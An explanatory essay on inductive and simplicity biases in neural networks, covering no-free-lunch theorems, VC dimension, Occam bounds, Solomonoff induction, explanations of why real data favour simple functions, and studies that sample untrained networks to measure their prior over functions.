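# Simplicity Biases in Neural Networks: How They Are Measured and Whether They Can Be Revised

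## What an inductive bias is and why every learner needs one

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to choose one generalisation over another when both fit the training data. A learner is any procedure that takes examples with known answers and returns a rule for answering new cases. Neural networks, the learners behind today's language models and image recognisers, can fit the same examples in an enormous number of ways, and the examples alone do not determine which one a given network will learn. Many researchers think that networks tend towards simple solutions, and that this simplicity bias explains much of their success on new cases. Whether they are right depends on what "simple" means and how one measures it. A further question is what anyone can do about the bias when it is wrong for the problem.

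Saying that a learner "prefers" one rule to another means only that it tends to return the first when both fit the data.

### Three switches and 256 rules

Three switches, A, B and C, control a lamp. Each switch is off (0) or on (1), so there are 8 possible settings. A rule determines whether the lamp is on or off at each setting, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Someone observes the lamp at six of the settings. With the switches written in the order A, B, C, the lamp is off at 000, 001 and 010, and on at 100, 101 and 111. Each observation halves the number of rules that fit, so four rules fit all six observations. They differ only at 011 and 110.

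| Rule that fits all six answers | Lamp at 011 | Lamp at 110 |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp follows A | 0 | 1 |
| The lamp follows A, but stays off when B is on and C is off | 0 | 0 |
| The lamp is on when A is on, or when B and C are both on | 1 | 1 |
| The lamp follows A while B is off, and follows C while B is on | 1 | 0 |

A learner with no preference among these four can only guess the two missing answers. Most people would pick "the lamp follows A" without hesitation, although nothing in the six answers favours it. Whatever leads them to pick it is their inductive bias. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) quotes a standard definition that Tom Mitchell gave in 1980: a bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples.

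### The no-free-lunch theorem

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) does the same arithmetic with bowls of oatmeal instead of lamps. Each of the four rules a learner could pick gets both unseen cases right in one of the four possible worlds, one case right in two worlds, and neither right in the last. Its average accuracy across the four worlds is one half, the same as guessing by coin flip.

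The general result goes back to *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996), and *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a compact version. Suppose the set of inputs is finite, the training set leaves some of them out, and error is measured only on those left out, with every mistake counted equally. Then, for any such training set, every learner has the same average error over all possible target functions, weighted equally: one half if there are two labels, nine tenths if there are ten. This is because, if all functions are equally likely, the label of an unseen input is independent of the labels already seen, so the training data carry no information about it.

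Critics object to that last step. Lattimore and Hutter point out that under this assumption, even after a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald go further and argue that giving every function equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, an assumption they see no reason to accept. They seem right, so the theorem does not show that all learning methods are equally good in the world we live in.

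A weaker claim holds without any averaging. Every learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well. If the lamp follows C while B is on, the learner that favours "follows A" gets both missing answers wrong, and a learner that favours selector switches gets both right. This shows that every such learner needs a bias and that every bias is wrong for some problems, but not which bias to have. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the same criticism of statistics: a statistician who begins by treating all functions as equally probable can infer nothing useful, and statistical theory gives no guidance on what to assume instead.

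### What a neural network is made of

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many small units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function. This is a fixed curve, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without activation functions, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear function. The architecture specifies how many units there are, how they connect and which of them share weights. It determines which functions the network can express, and the values of the weights determine which of these it computes.

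Training usually starts from random weights and proceeds by gradient descent. The algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the error on the training examples, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Developers typically train large models in two stages. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model trains on broad data; a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller, more specific dataset.

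### Restrictions and preferences

A restriction bias excludes some rules entirely. Suppose a learner can express only rules that depend on at most one switch. It then has 8 candidate rules instead of 256: the lamp is always off, always on, follows one switch, or does the opposite of one switch. After six answers, only "the lamp follows A" remains.

A preference bias keeps every rule available but ranks some above others. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a soft inductive bias and illustrates it by fitting a curve with a high-order polynomial, where the penalty on each coefficient grows with its power of x. When the points lie on a straight line, minimising the error plus the penalty gives a straight line. Otherwise, the fit includes higher powers where they reduce the error by more than they add to the penalty. Wilson compared a penalised 15th-order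 polynomial with unpenalised 15th-order and 2nd-order polynomials on three problems of differing complexity, with varying amounts of data. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as both of the others in every case.

The difference matters most when the bias is wrong. Suppose a seventh answer shows that the lamp is on at 011. The learner with the preference drops "follows A" and turns to one of the two rules that still fit, but the restricted learner has no rule left. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, identified a fundamental difficulty for the systems of their day, which was that a learner whose fixed language cannot describe a concept cannot learn it from any number of examples. Large neural networks rarely have this problem. According to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a debate about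 language models and linguistics, the biases of such networks depend less on the hard limits on what they can express than on the many soft constraints within those limits.

### Designed and unplanned biases

Engineers build some biases in on purpose. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so shifting the picture shifts the network's internal response to match. This property is called translation equivariance. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) lists several such design choices and the assumption behind each. For instance, stacking many layers favours functions composed of simpler ones.

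Other biases are unplanned. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) attributes a network's bias to the combined effect of its architecture, initial weights, optimisation algorithm, training procedure, stopping point, any added penalties and error measure. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call a bias implicit when nobody designed the algorithm to have it. Training data can also create a bias. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman (2018) cites the finding that networks trained to recognise objects develop a shape bias, which children also show when they learn their first words.

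We cannot infer a network's bias from its architecture alone, even the part of the bias that was designed in. Wilson reports that vision transformers, which have no built-in guarantee of translation equivariance, can become more translation-equivariant after training than convolutional networks. Sampling artefacts inside convolutional networks make their built-in guarantee imperfect in practice.

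### Why the bias concerns functions and not weights

A network's bias is better described by the functions it favours than by its weights, because different weights can produce the same function. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same. The effect of keeping weights small also depends on the model. In Wilson's polynomial, a penalty that treats all coefficients alike and a penalty that grows with the power both favour small coefficients, but only the growing one strongly favours simple curves. Wilson argues that a well-known textbook lesson, that Bayesian model comparison favours polynomials of middling order, is an artefact of assuming the first kind of penalty.

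The prior over functions decides the answers on new cases. This prior is the probability that the network expresses each function when its weights take random values, before any training. For the lamp, it is a list of 256 probabilities. Suppose "the lamp follows A" starts out ten times as probable as each of the three other functions that fit the six answers. After those answers, it holds 10/13 of the remaining probability, about 77 per cent, even though the answers fit all four functions equally well. A restriction gives the functions it rules out a prior probability of zero.

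However, the prior describes an untrained network. Gradient descent might select among the functions that fit the training data in proportion to their prior probability, or it might add a further bias, and only experiments can settle which.

### Measuring simplicity

The most general measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity: the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a string of a million 1s, which a few words describe completely, whereas the record of a million coin tosses will probably need about a million bits. A rule is an object of this kind as well. List the lamp's states in order from 000 to 111, and "the lamp follows A" becomes 00001111. (With strings this short the measure is not worth much, since the result depends on the programming language up to a constant, and the constant swamps eight bits.)

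Very few objects are simple in this sense. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state the standard bound in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*: among all binary strings of a given length, the share that a program can shorten by k bits or more is at most 2^(1−k). For k = 11, the limit is about one string in a thousand. So the no-free-lunch theorem averages almost entirely over targets with no pattern to find. By contrast, when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real image and tabular datasets, most of the labels shrank well below the length of a plain list.

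A preference for simple rules can fail even when the correct rule is simple. Lattimore and Hutter take the sixteen four-digit binary numbers and a target that copies the first digit. If the training set consists of the first eight numbers, which all begin with 0, the simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", and it is wrong about all of the other eight. If the training examples were chosen at random, the same preference would very likely find the right rule.

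No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use computable stand-ins called complexity proxies. These include the size of a file after compression, the frequency content of a function (how rapidly its output oscillates as the input changes) and its total variation (how much the output rises and falls in total). Compressed size gives only an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity, so it can prove that an object is simple but not that it is complex. For example, an ordinary compression program gains little on the digits of π beyond packing them more tightly, even though a short program can print as many of them as you like. Two proxies may also give conflicting results for the same function, so a claim that networks favour simplicity means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

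### Simplicity is not unification

Unification means covering many cases with one rule or mechanism instead of a separate one for each. A unified description is usually also the simpler one, because a long list of separate cases takes a lot of space to write down, but a short list can be simpler than a rule. Suppose a courier's pricing formula takes 100 bits to state and a single price takes 10. A list of prices for five parcels takes 50 bits, so it is simpler than the formula. For twenty parcels the list takes 200 bits, and the formula is simpler. A learner that minimises description length switches from list to formula at around ten parcels, whereas a learner biased towards unification would choose the formula from the start. Evidence that a network moved from memorising to a general rule is therefore not yet evidence that it is biased towards generality as such.

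### Three things "revising a bias" can mean

Data can override a bias that is a preference, but a restriction holds until someone removes it. When the seventh answer about the lamp ruled out the learner's favourite rule, the learner moved on to another. Its preference did not change, so with a new lamp it would again start by suspecting a single switch. Wilson describes an experiment in which researchers gave a neural network a soft preference for rotational symmetry instead of a hard guarantee. On molecules, where the symmetry holds, the network reached near-perfect symmetry with very little data. On data with only approximate symmetry, or none, it significantly outperformed networks with the guarantee built in.

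A person or program can also replace a learner's bias, in which case the learner generalises differently from the same data. Gordon and desJardins give a toy example. A learner sees that a small blue cube stays put on a table and that a small red sphere rolls off. If it favours size and colour, it will predict that a small blue sphere stays put; if it attends only to shape, it will predict that the sphere rolls. Changing from the first kind of learner to the second replaces the bias. A program can do this automatically by searching a space of possible biases for one that works better. However, Gordon and desJardins note that a system that shifts its bias is, taken as a whole, another bias. Whether a learner has replaced its bias or only followed a fixed rule for changing it depends on where one draws the boundary of the learner.

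Reasoned revision is more demanding because the system itself must recognise the bias as an assumption it has been making and give reasons for changing it. The lamp learner would have to represent the assumption that only one switch matters, notice that the casing labels switch B "selector", and conclude that the assumption is unsafe for this lamp, all before it saw any new answers. Storing the bias explicitly is not enough. Gordon and desJardins imagine a problem with 200 features, of which a human expert knows that 50 matter. If the system stores relevance explicitly, the expert can quickly tag those 50, whereas if the assumption is built into the search code, someone has to rewrite the code or tag every relevant hypothesis. The explicit version makes the bias much easier to state and change, but the expert, not the system, still supplies the reasons for changing it.

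## What the theorems say about simplicity and generalisation

Statistical learning theory studies when good performance on training examples guarantees good performance on new ones. Its central theorem supports preferring simple classes of rules, which is different from preferring simple individual rules, and it does not cover neural networks. Other theorems do cover neural networks, but they depend on a choice of language for describing rules, which the mathematics does not determine.

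### Capacity and uniform convergence

The theory assumes that training examples and future cases come independently from one unknown probability distribution. A rule's true error is the probability that it gets a new case wrong, and its training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. The generalisation gap is the difference between the two. For a single rule chosen in advance, the gap is almost certainly small once there are a few thousand examples, for the same reason that a large opinion poll usually comes close to the true figure. But a learner picks its rule after seeing the data. With enough rules to choose from, some will fit the training examples by luck, and a learner that searches for a good fit will find them.

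Uniform convergence rules this out. A class of rules has this property if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size at which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class has a training error within ε of its true error. The same sample size must work for every data distribution.

Whether a class has this property depends on its capacity, or how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. For problems with two labels, the standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In the earlier example of the lamp with three switches, eight rules depend on at most one switch. Together they produce all eight on/off patterns over the settings 100, 010 and 001. Any four settings have sixteen possible patterns, too many for eight rules, so the VC dimension of this class is 3. The full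 set of 256 rules has a VC dimension of 8.

In 1971, Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved the central result, that a class has uniform convergence if and only if its capacity is finite. Lower capacity gives a stronger guarantee, which is a reason to work with a simple class, although a class can be so simple that even its best rule is bad. Structural risk minimisation refines this advice by ordering classes by capacity and picking the rule with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty for the capacity of its class. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that neither piece of advice assumes that the world is simple. The guarantee limits the gap between training error and true error for every distribution.

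Capacity also doesn't depend on whether the individual rules are simple. Goldblum and colleagues imagine an engineer who chooses among 100 million models by testing each one on 20,000 fresh examples. With more than 99 per cent probability, the chosen model's error on those examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. The calculation would be the same if every model were extremely complicated, because the only thing about the models that matters is how many there are. Conversely, a class that looks very simple can have unlimited capacity. The sine curves sin(αx) have a single adjustable number, α, but Sterkenburg and colleagues cite them as a class with infinite VC dimension.

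### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues reported an experiment that made this theory look inapplicable to neural networks. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of networks trained without any of the usual methods for discouraging overfitting.

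| Network | Training, real labels | Test, real labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three plain layers of 512 units | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

The networks memorised labels unrelated to the pictures, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks could also fit pictures of pure noise.

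The random-label results are evidence that the class of functions training reaches is not simple, even if the network's architecture can express far more. Networks trained on random labels had training error at or near zero. No rule can predict these labels better than chance, so every rule has a true error of 90 per cent. If the reachable class had low capacity for the amount of data, training error would also have been near 90 per cent.

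The networks also were not trading fit for simplicity in the way that structural risk minimisation does. The small Inception network scored 89.05 per cent on the test images with two common regularisers (random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights) and 85.75 per cent with neither. The regularisers helped, but the network kept most of its test accuracy without them. Most of the networks could still fit random labels when trained with the weight penalty, though AlexNet could not.

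When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks again fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Benign interpolation is when a learner fits its training data perfectly, noise included, and still does well on new cases. Classical bounds cannot certify it. If a tenth of all labels are unpredictable noise, a learner with zero training error has a true error of at least 10 per cent, so no valid bound on the gap between the two can be smaller than that, however much data the learner has. These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers the worst possible distribution. A class without the guarantee can still do well on the distributions that occur in practice, though the theorem does not explain why.

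### The Occam bound

Another kind of theorem gives each rule its own guarantee, so it can handle classes of unlimited capacity. Before seeing any data, we assign each rule a binary codeword so that no codeword is the beginning of another. If a rule's codeword is K bits long, 2^(−K) can serve as its prior probability, because these values add up to at most 1 over all the rules.

Now consider a rule whose true error is greater than some number ε. The chance that it gets m independent examples right is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Choose ε for each rule so that e^(−εm) equals δ × 2^(−K), which means that rules with longer codewords get a larger ε. The probability that any rule at all fits every example despite having an error above its own ε is then at most the sum of these terms, and that sum is at most δ. Solving for ε gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 −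 δ, every rule that fits all m examples satisfies

**error ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m**

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) traces bounds of this type to David McAllester's work in the late 1990s.

With m = 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a rule with a 20-bit codeword that fits all the examples has an error of at most about 1.7 per cent. For a 500-bit codeword the limit is about 35 per cent, and beyond roughly 717 bits it passes 50 per cent, the error rate of a coin flip on a problem with two labels. Wilson uses a more general version that allows for training errors. When errors are counted as 0 or 1, it limits the true error to the training error plus the square root of (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m). This bound is weaker when the fit is perfect, giving about 9 per cent for the 20-bit rule and 42 per cent for the 500-bit one.

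### The same rule in another code

Suppose someone swaps two codewords, so that the rule that had the 20-bit codeword now has the 500-bit one. The new code is as legitimate as the old one. The rule labels every input as before, so it still fits all 1,000 examples and its true error is unchanged, but the guarantee on its error weakens from 1.7 per cent to 35 per cent.

The two figures are consistent because both are upper limits, and the second is just weaker. But the example shows that a rule's code length depends on the code, and the bound is valid for any code that someone chooses before seeing the data. The 20-bit rule has a low limit because at most 2^20 rules, about a million, can have codewords of 20 bits or fewer. With so few candidates, a bad one is unlikely to fit 1,000 examples by luck. The limit for each rule therefore reflects how many rules have codewords at least as short, and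 the proof gives no reason to assign the shortest codewords to the rules that people find simple.

Wilson answers this with the invariance theorem, by which Kolmogorov complexities in two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most the length of the shortest program that translates one language into the other. Wilson puts this length at kilobytes at most in typical cases, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. However, the bound divides complexity by the number of examples, not their size on disk. One kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, which would add about 11 percentage points to the limit for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and about half a point for a million images. With 1,000 examples, it would make the limit useless. A translator between two ordinary languages is short, but the theorem also allows languages whose translators are enormous. Wilson's answer therefore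 works for datasets with many examples and for languages that people would actually use, and restricting the choice to those languages is itself an assumption about which languages are reasonable.

### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal method of prediction that applies the preference for short programs to every hypothesis a computer could run. In its usual form, it gives each hypothesis a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is now the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity. It predicts the next item in a sequence by taking a weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions, and shifts weight towards those that have predicted well so far.

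Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains the appeal of such a mixture. Suppose that at each step a predictor receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm (base 2) of the probability it gave to what happened next, so that a blind guess between 0 and 1 adds one bit. The mixture gives any sequence at least 2^(−K) times the probability that a K-bit member gives it, so its total penalty is at most K bits greater than that member's. For example, if a 20-bit predictor does very well on a sequence of a billion digits, the mixture's total penalty on that sequence is at most 20 bits greater.

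However, this proof works for any set of positive weights, with −log₂(weight) in place of K, so it gives no special reason to prefer weights that favour short programs. Any such learner must rank nearly all hypotheses very low, because infinitely many positive weights can add up to 1 only if all but finitely many of them are tiny. The choice of language again determines which hypotheses it ranks high.

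The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no predictor that a computer can run will succeed on every sequence that a computer can generate. For any such predictor, one can construct a sequence by always choosing as the next digit one that the predictor rates as no more likely than the other. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor never succeeds on it. Solomonoff's method escapes this argument only because no computer can run it in full, and Sterkenburg concludes that the attempt to have both universality and computability fails. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), prediction in the idealised case works once the sequence is sufficiently longer than the program that generates it. The paper also gives an efficient version, which depends on the unproven assumption that one can feasibly estimate a time-limited form of Kolmogorov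 complexity.

### The case for flexible models that favour simplicity

Wilson, like Goldblum and colleagues, uses these tools to explain why networks generalise. On their account, a network can fit almost any data but is biased towards functions with short descriptions. If the real pattern has a short description, the network learns something close to it and generalises. If the labels are random, the network memorises them using a function with a long description. Wilson argues that benign interpolation is therefore neither mysterious nor peculiar to neural networks. The penalised polynomial, at order 150, favours simple curves but can also fit pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method for fitting smooth functions, reproduces the results of the experiment on CIFAR-10 with partly random labels.

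Code length, unlike capacity, also distinguishes the two halves of that experiment. Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and a rule that fits them all will almost certainly need a codeword about that long. With a codeword of that length, the Occam bound on error is 230 per cent, which is useless because error cannot exceed 100 per cent. Goldblum and colleagues prove that, on random labels, a model whose description is much shorter than the list of labels almost certainly does little better than guessing, even on the training data. For the real labels, Wilson cites Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, who compressed a network with millions of weights and obtained a bound of 16.6 per cent on its classification error, with at least 95 per cent probability. For comparison, the zero-error formula gives 16.6 per cent on 50,000 images only if the codeword is shorter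 than about 12,000 bits, or 1.5 kilobytes.

Goldblum and colleagues also looked for the preference on data the networks weren't designed for. They took spreadsheet-style data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the pictures. These networks favour patterns among neighbouring pixels, but in these pictures it meant nothing for two pixels to be neighbours. The networks still did well on test data, and compression-based bounds accounted for most of their performance.

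Another experiment tested GPT-3, a family of language models from 2020, on number sequences generated by small formulas made of addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The researchers defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The average probability that the models gave to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose, and the largest model favoured simple sequences more strongly than much smaller ones. The models could have learned this preference from their training text, so the researchers also sampled short binary sequences from untrained GPT-2 models with random weights. Repetitive sequences came up far more often than they would if all sequences were equally likely. These experiments show a preference for simplicity, but their complexity measures are all proxies defined on narrow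 families of sequences, so they do not establish a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity in general.

### Simple classes and simple models

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the last step of this explanation lacks support. As they reconstruct it, its proponents find a preference that nobody designed, such as one for functions with small weights or short descriptions, call the preferred functions simple, and conclude that preferring them is good for generalisation. In the classical theory, "simple" describes a class of functions, and a theorem links the simplicity of the class to a small generalisation gap whatever the world is like. In the new accounts, it describes an individual function, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual functions. They think that the word "simplicity" is now used in place of a proof, which makes a substantive assumption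 about which functions are good look like a familiar piece of scientific method.

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues and argue that the Occam bound is not such a theorem, because these bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code. Whether they are short depends on the learning problem, and the bound cannot guarantee it.

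They seem right about this, but it weakens Wilson's position less than it might appear. The Occam bound is valid for every distribution, just like the classical theorem, and for CIFAR-10 nobody had to assume that a short description exists, because Lotfi and colleagues produced one. Given that a network compresses this far and fits this well, the bound explains why the compressed version has low error on new images. Wilson says this version often performs nearly as well as the original. Sterkenburg and colleagues themselves note that Wilson's central bound is essentially structural risk minimisation with weights based on Kolmogorov complexity, so it is closer to the classical theory than either side makes it sound.

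The bound does not explain why photographs of cats and trucks have a short labelling rule in the codes that suit neural networks, when nearly all conceivable labellings have none. It also does not explain why training finds the short rule. A theorem that holds for every code and every distribution cannot answer the first question, so the answer has to come from facts about the data.

### Why simple functions might suit real data

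Perhaps the world itself is simple. Chen (2022), in *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, observes that physical laws are strikingly simple although they did not have to be, and proposes accepting simplicity as a fundamental guide in the search for them. *Laws of Physics* (2023) states this principle, which has no more basic justification, as "Other things being equal, simpler propositions are more likely to be laws."

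The principle is deliberately about which propositions are laws, not which are true. A simple law can entail a more complicated statement, which must then be at least as probable as the law, so "simpler is more likely to be true" cannot hold in general. This restriction also makes the principle hard to apply to neural networks. The boundary between photographs of cats and photographs of dogs is not a law of nature, and nobody has shown that simple physical laws lead to a simple boundary there. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the explanation gets the direction of inference wrong. The success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but we cannot then use that simplicity to explain the success without further support.

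The simplicity could also come from the people who collect the data. CIFAR-10's designers, for example, chose to have ten classes and to assign each picture to exactly one. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss this possibility without endorsing it. Sorting and standardising data could be enough to leave simple patterns that a flexible learner then finds, even if nobody put them there deliberately. They concede that the idea fits some cases better than others, since internet text goes into language models with little construction beyond the decision to count it as language. If curation were the main source of this simplicity, networks should do much worse on uncurated data. The success of language models suggests that curation is at most a partial explanation.

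Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, give a more specific answer for images. They accept that gradient descent favours low-norm functions, roughly those that avoid large and rapid changes, but use the statistics of images to explain why such functions are the right ones. In the 1990s, Ruderman and Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream and measured how much the brightness fluctuated at each spatial frequency k (how rapidly it oscillates across the picture). The fluctuation followed a power law, A/k^(2−η), where A reflects overall contrast and η is a small correction. A power law keeps its form when one zooms in or out, so the statistics look the same at every scale. Brightness mostly changes slowly within an object and jumps at its edge. Batterman and Woodward argue that low-norm functions joined end to end approximate this pattern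 well, and that networks also use correlations among three or more pixels at a time. They add that few pictures are halfway between a cat and a dog, so most of the data are far from the boundary that the network has to find.

This is the most promising answer because it can be shown to be wrong. It implies that current networks may fail on data without this structure, and Batterman and Woodward report that they do. However, brightness can vary smoothly across a picture without the classifier being a smooth function, because brightness is a function of position within a picture, while a classifier maps whole pictures to labels. The scarcity of ambiguous pictures is more directly relevant to the classifier.

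An explanation of this kind is local, applying only to a particular domain. It resembles the philosopher John Norton's view that facts about a domain, not general rules, license inductive inferences. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe it as something of a retreat, since the classical theory's advice applied to every domain and this approach requires a separate investigation of each. They also doubt whether the structure that Batterman and Woodward describe still counts as simplicity. The retreat may be necessary, though. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Damien Teney and colleagues (2025), who studied networks with the standard activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero. They found that the simplicity bias of these networks is nearly optimal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, including learning from tables. Goldblum and colleagues, however, found that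 convolutional networks did well on tables. Both findings can be true, because a network can beat guessing by a wide margin on a table of airline delays even if a different bias would suit that table better.

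## Sampling untrained networks to measure their preferences

The Occam bound holds for any code fixed in advance, but it does not specify which code to use. An untrained network's prior over functions defines one such code, in which a function f with prior probability P(f) gets a codeword of about −log₂ P(f) bits. Researchers can then measure whether the functions with short codewords are simple.

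### Drawing weights at random

Take a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and a single output that counts as 1 if it is positive and as 0 otherwise. Draw every weight at random from a bell curve centred on zero. Feed in all 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs in order and write down the outputs as a string of 128 bits. This string is the function that the network expresses with those weights. Then draw new weights and repeat. The share of draws that give a particular string is an estimate of its probability, which is

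**P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ**

Here θ is the full set of weights and p(θ) is the distribution they come from. The term 1[N(θ) = f] equals 1 if the network with weights θ expresses f, and 0 otherwise. So P(f) is the probability that a network with weights sampled from p(θ) expresses f.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues sampled an untrained network 100 million times, using 10 layers of 40 units. *Nature Communications* published the paper in January 2025 as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. The network can express all 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If all were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 100 million draws would be less than one in 10²².

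Some functions came up again and again. With the standard activation function, ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, a function's probability was close to 1/(88.7 × rank), where the most common function has rank 1. By this formula, the most common function appears in about 1 per cent of draws and the hundredth most common in about 0.01 per cent.

Nearly all functions have probabilities far below 10⁻⁸, so any given one will almost certainly not appear in 100 million draws. For these functions, the researchers had to estimate averages over large groups.

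### Scoring a function's complexity

Mingard and colleagues scored each string with a measure based on an algorithm that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. The algorithm scans the string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it matches no stretch that starts earlier in the string. The score is the average number of words from a forward and a backward scan, multiplied by log₂ of the string's length. The exceptions are strings of all 0s or all 1s, which score log₂ of their length.

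Suppose the lamp has four switches, A to D, so that each rule is a string of 16 bits. "The lamp follows D" is 0101010101010101. The algorithm cuts it into three words, 0, 1 and 01010101010101, because everything after the first two bits repeats what came before. Reading the string backwards also gives three words, so the score is 4 × 3 = 12. The irregular string 0110100010111001 becomes 0, 1, 10, 100, 0101, 1100 and 1. It has seven words in either direction and scores 28. That is more than the string's 16 bits, so the score is useful for ranking strings but doesn't count bits. Mingard and colleagues note that the measure stretches the upper end of the scale, and the highest score they saw for strings of 128 bits was 179.

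Two other proxies are total variation, which for a string is the number of times neighbouring bits differ, and sensitivity, which is the share of single-switch flips that change the output. The table gives scores for four rules on all three measures.

| Rule | String | Lempel–Ziv score | Changes between neighbours | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows A | 0000000011111111 | 12 | 1 | 25% |
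| Follows D | 0101010101010101 | 12 | 15 | 25% |
| On if an odd number of switches are on | 0110100110010110 | 28 | 10 | 100% |
| No obvious pattern | 0110100010111001 | 28 | 9 | 62.5% |

The first two rules differ only in which switch matters, and they have the same Lempel–Ziv score and sensitivity. Their numbers of changes are at opposite extremes, because that number depends on the order in which we list the settings. The third rule, parity, takes one short sentence to state, but its Lempel–Ziv score is as high as that of the string with no obvious pattern, and its sensitivity is the highest possible. A fourth proxy, entropy, depends only on the proportion of 1s, so it is the same for all these rules, which each have eight 1s.

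Proxies for the complexity of a curve can also disagree. The curve sin(10x) is more complex than sin(x) by both frequency content and total variation, because it oscillates ten times as fast and rises and falls ten times as much in total over one cycle of sin(x). But a gentle ramp from 0 to 1 and a sudden jump from 0 to 1 both have a total variation of 1, although the jump contains far more high-frequency content.

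For functions of a few binary inputs, these disagreements do not seem to change the main conclusion. Mingard and colleagues got qualitatively the same result when they repeated their main comparison with entropy and with the length of a logical formula for the function. As far as they know, nobody has compared the proxies this way on popular image datasets.

### An exponential preference for simple functions

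In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis sampled ReLU networks on binary inputs and found that probability falls roughly exponentially as complexity rises. As *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* describes it, the pattern fits an approximate upper limit,

**P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)**

where K(f) is the proxy score, and a and b are constants that depend on the network and the proxy but not on f. If a is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the limit. For ReLU networks the pattern hardly depended on the distribution from which the weights came.

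The formula is modelled on a theorem that Leonid Levin proved in 1974. If a computer runs a program made of random bits, a particular program of K bits comes up with probability 2^(−K), so an output whose shortest program has K bits must appear at least that often. Levin showed that it can exceed this probability by at most a constant factor. However, his proof of this upper limit works only for a distribution that no computer can calculate, and Mingard and colleagues point out that it fails for computable ones. A neural network is computable, so the evidence for the formula is its agreement with the samples.

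A network made of a single unit with no constant offset is provably equally likely to produce any proportion of 1s across its possible inputs when its weights are drawn at random from any of a broad family of distributions. Only one function outputs no 1s, while very many output a roughly even mix, so an individual lopsided function is far more probable than an individual balanced one. In infinitely wide ReLU networks, this bias toward lopsided functions grows stronger with every layer. It doesn't account for the whole simplicity bias, because even among functions with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, sampled networks produced 0101… much more often than average.

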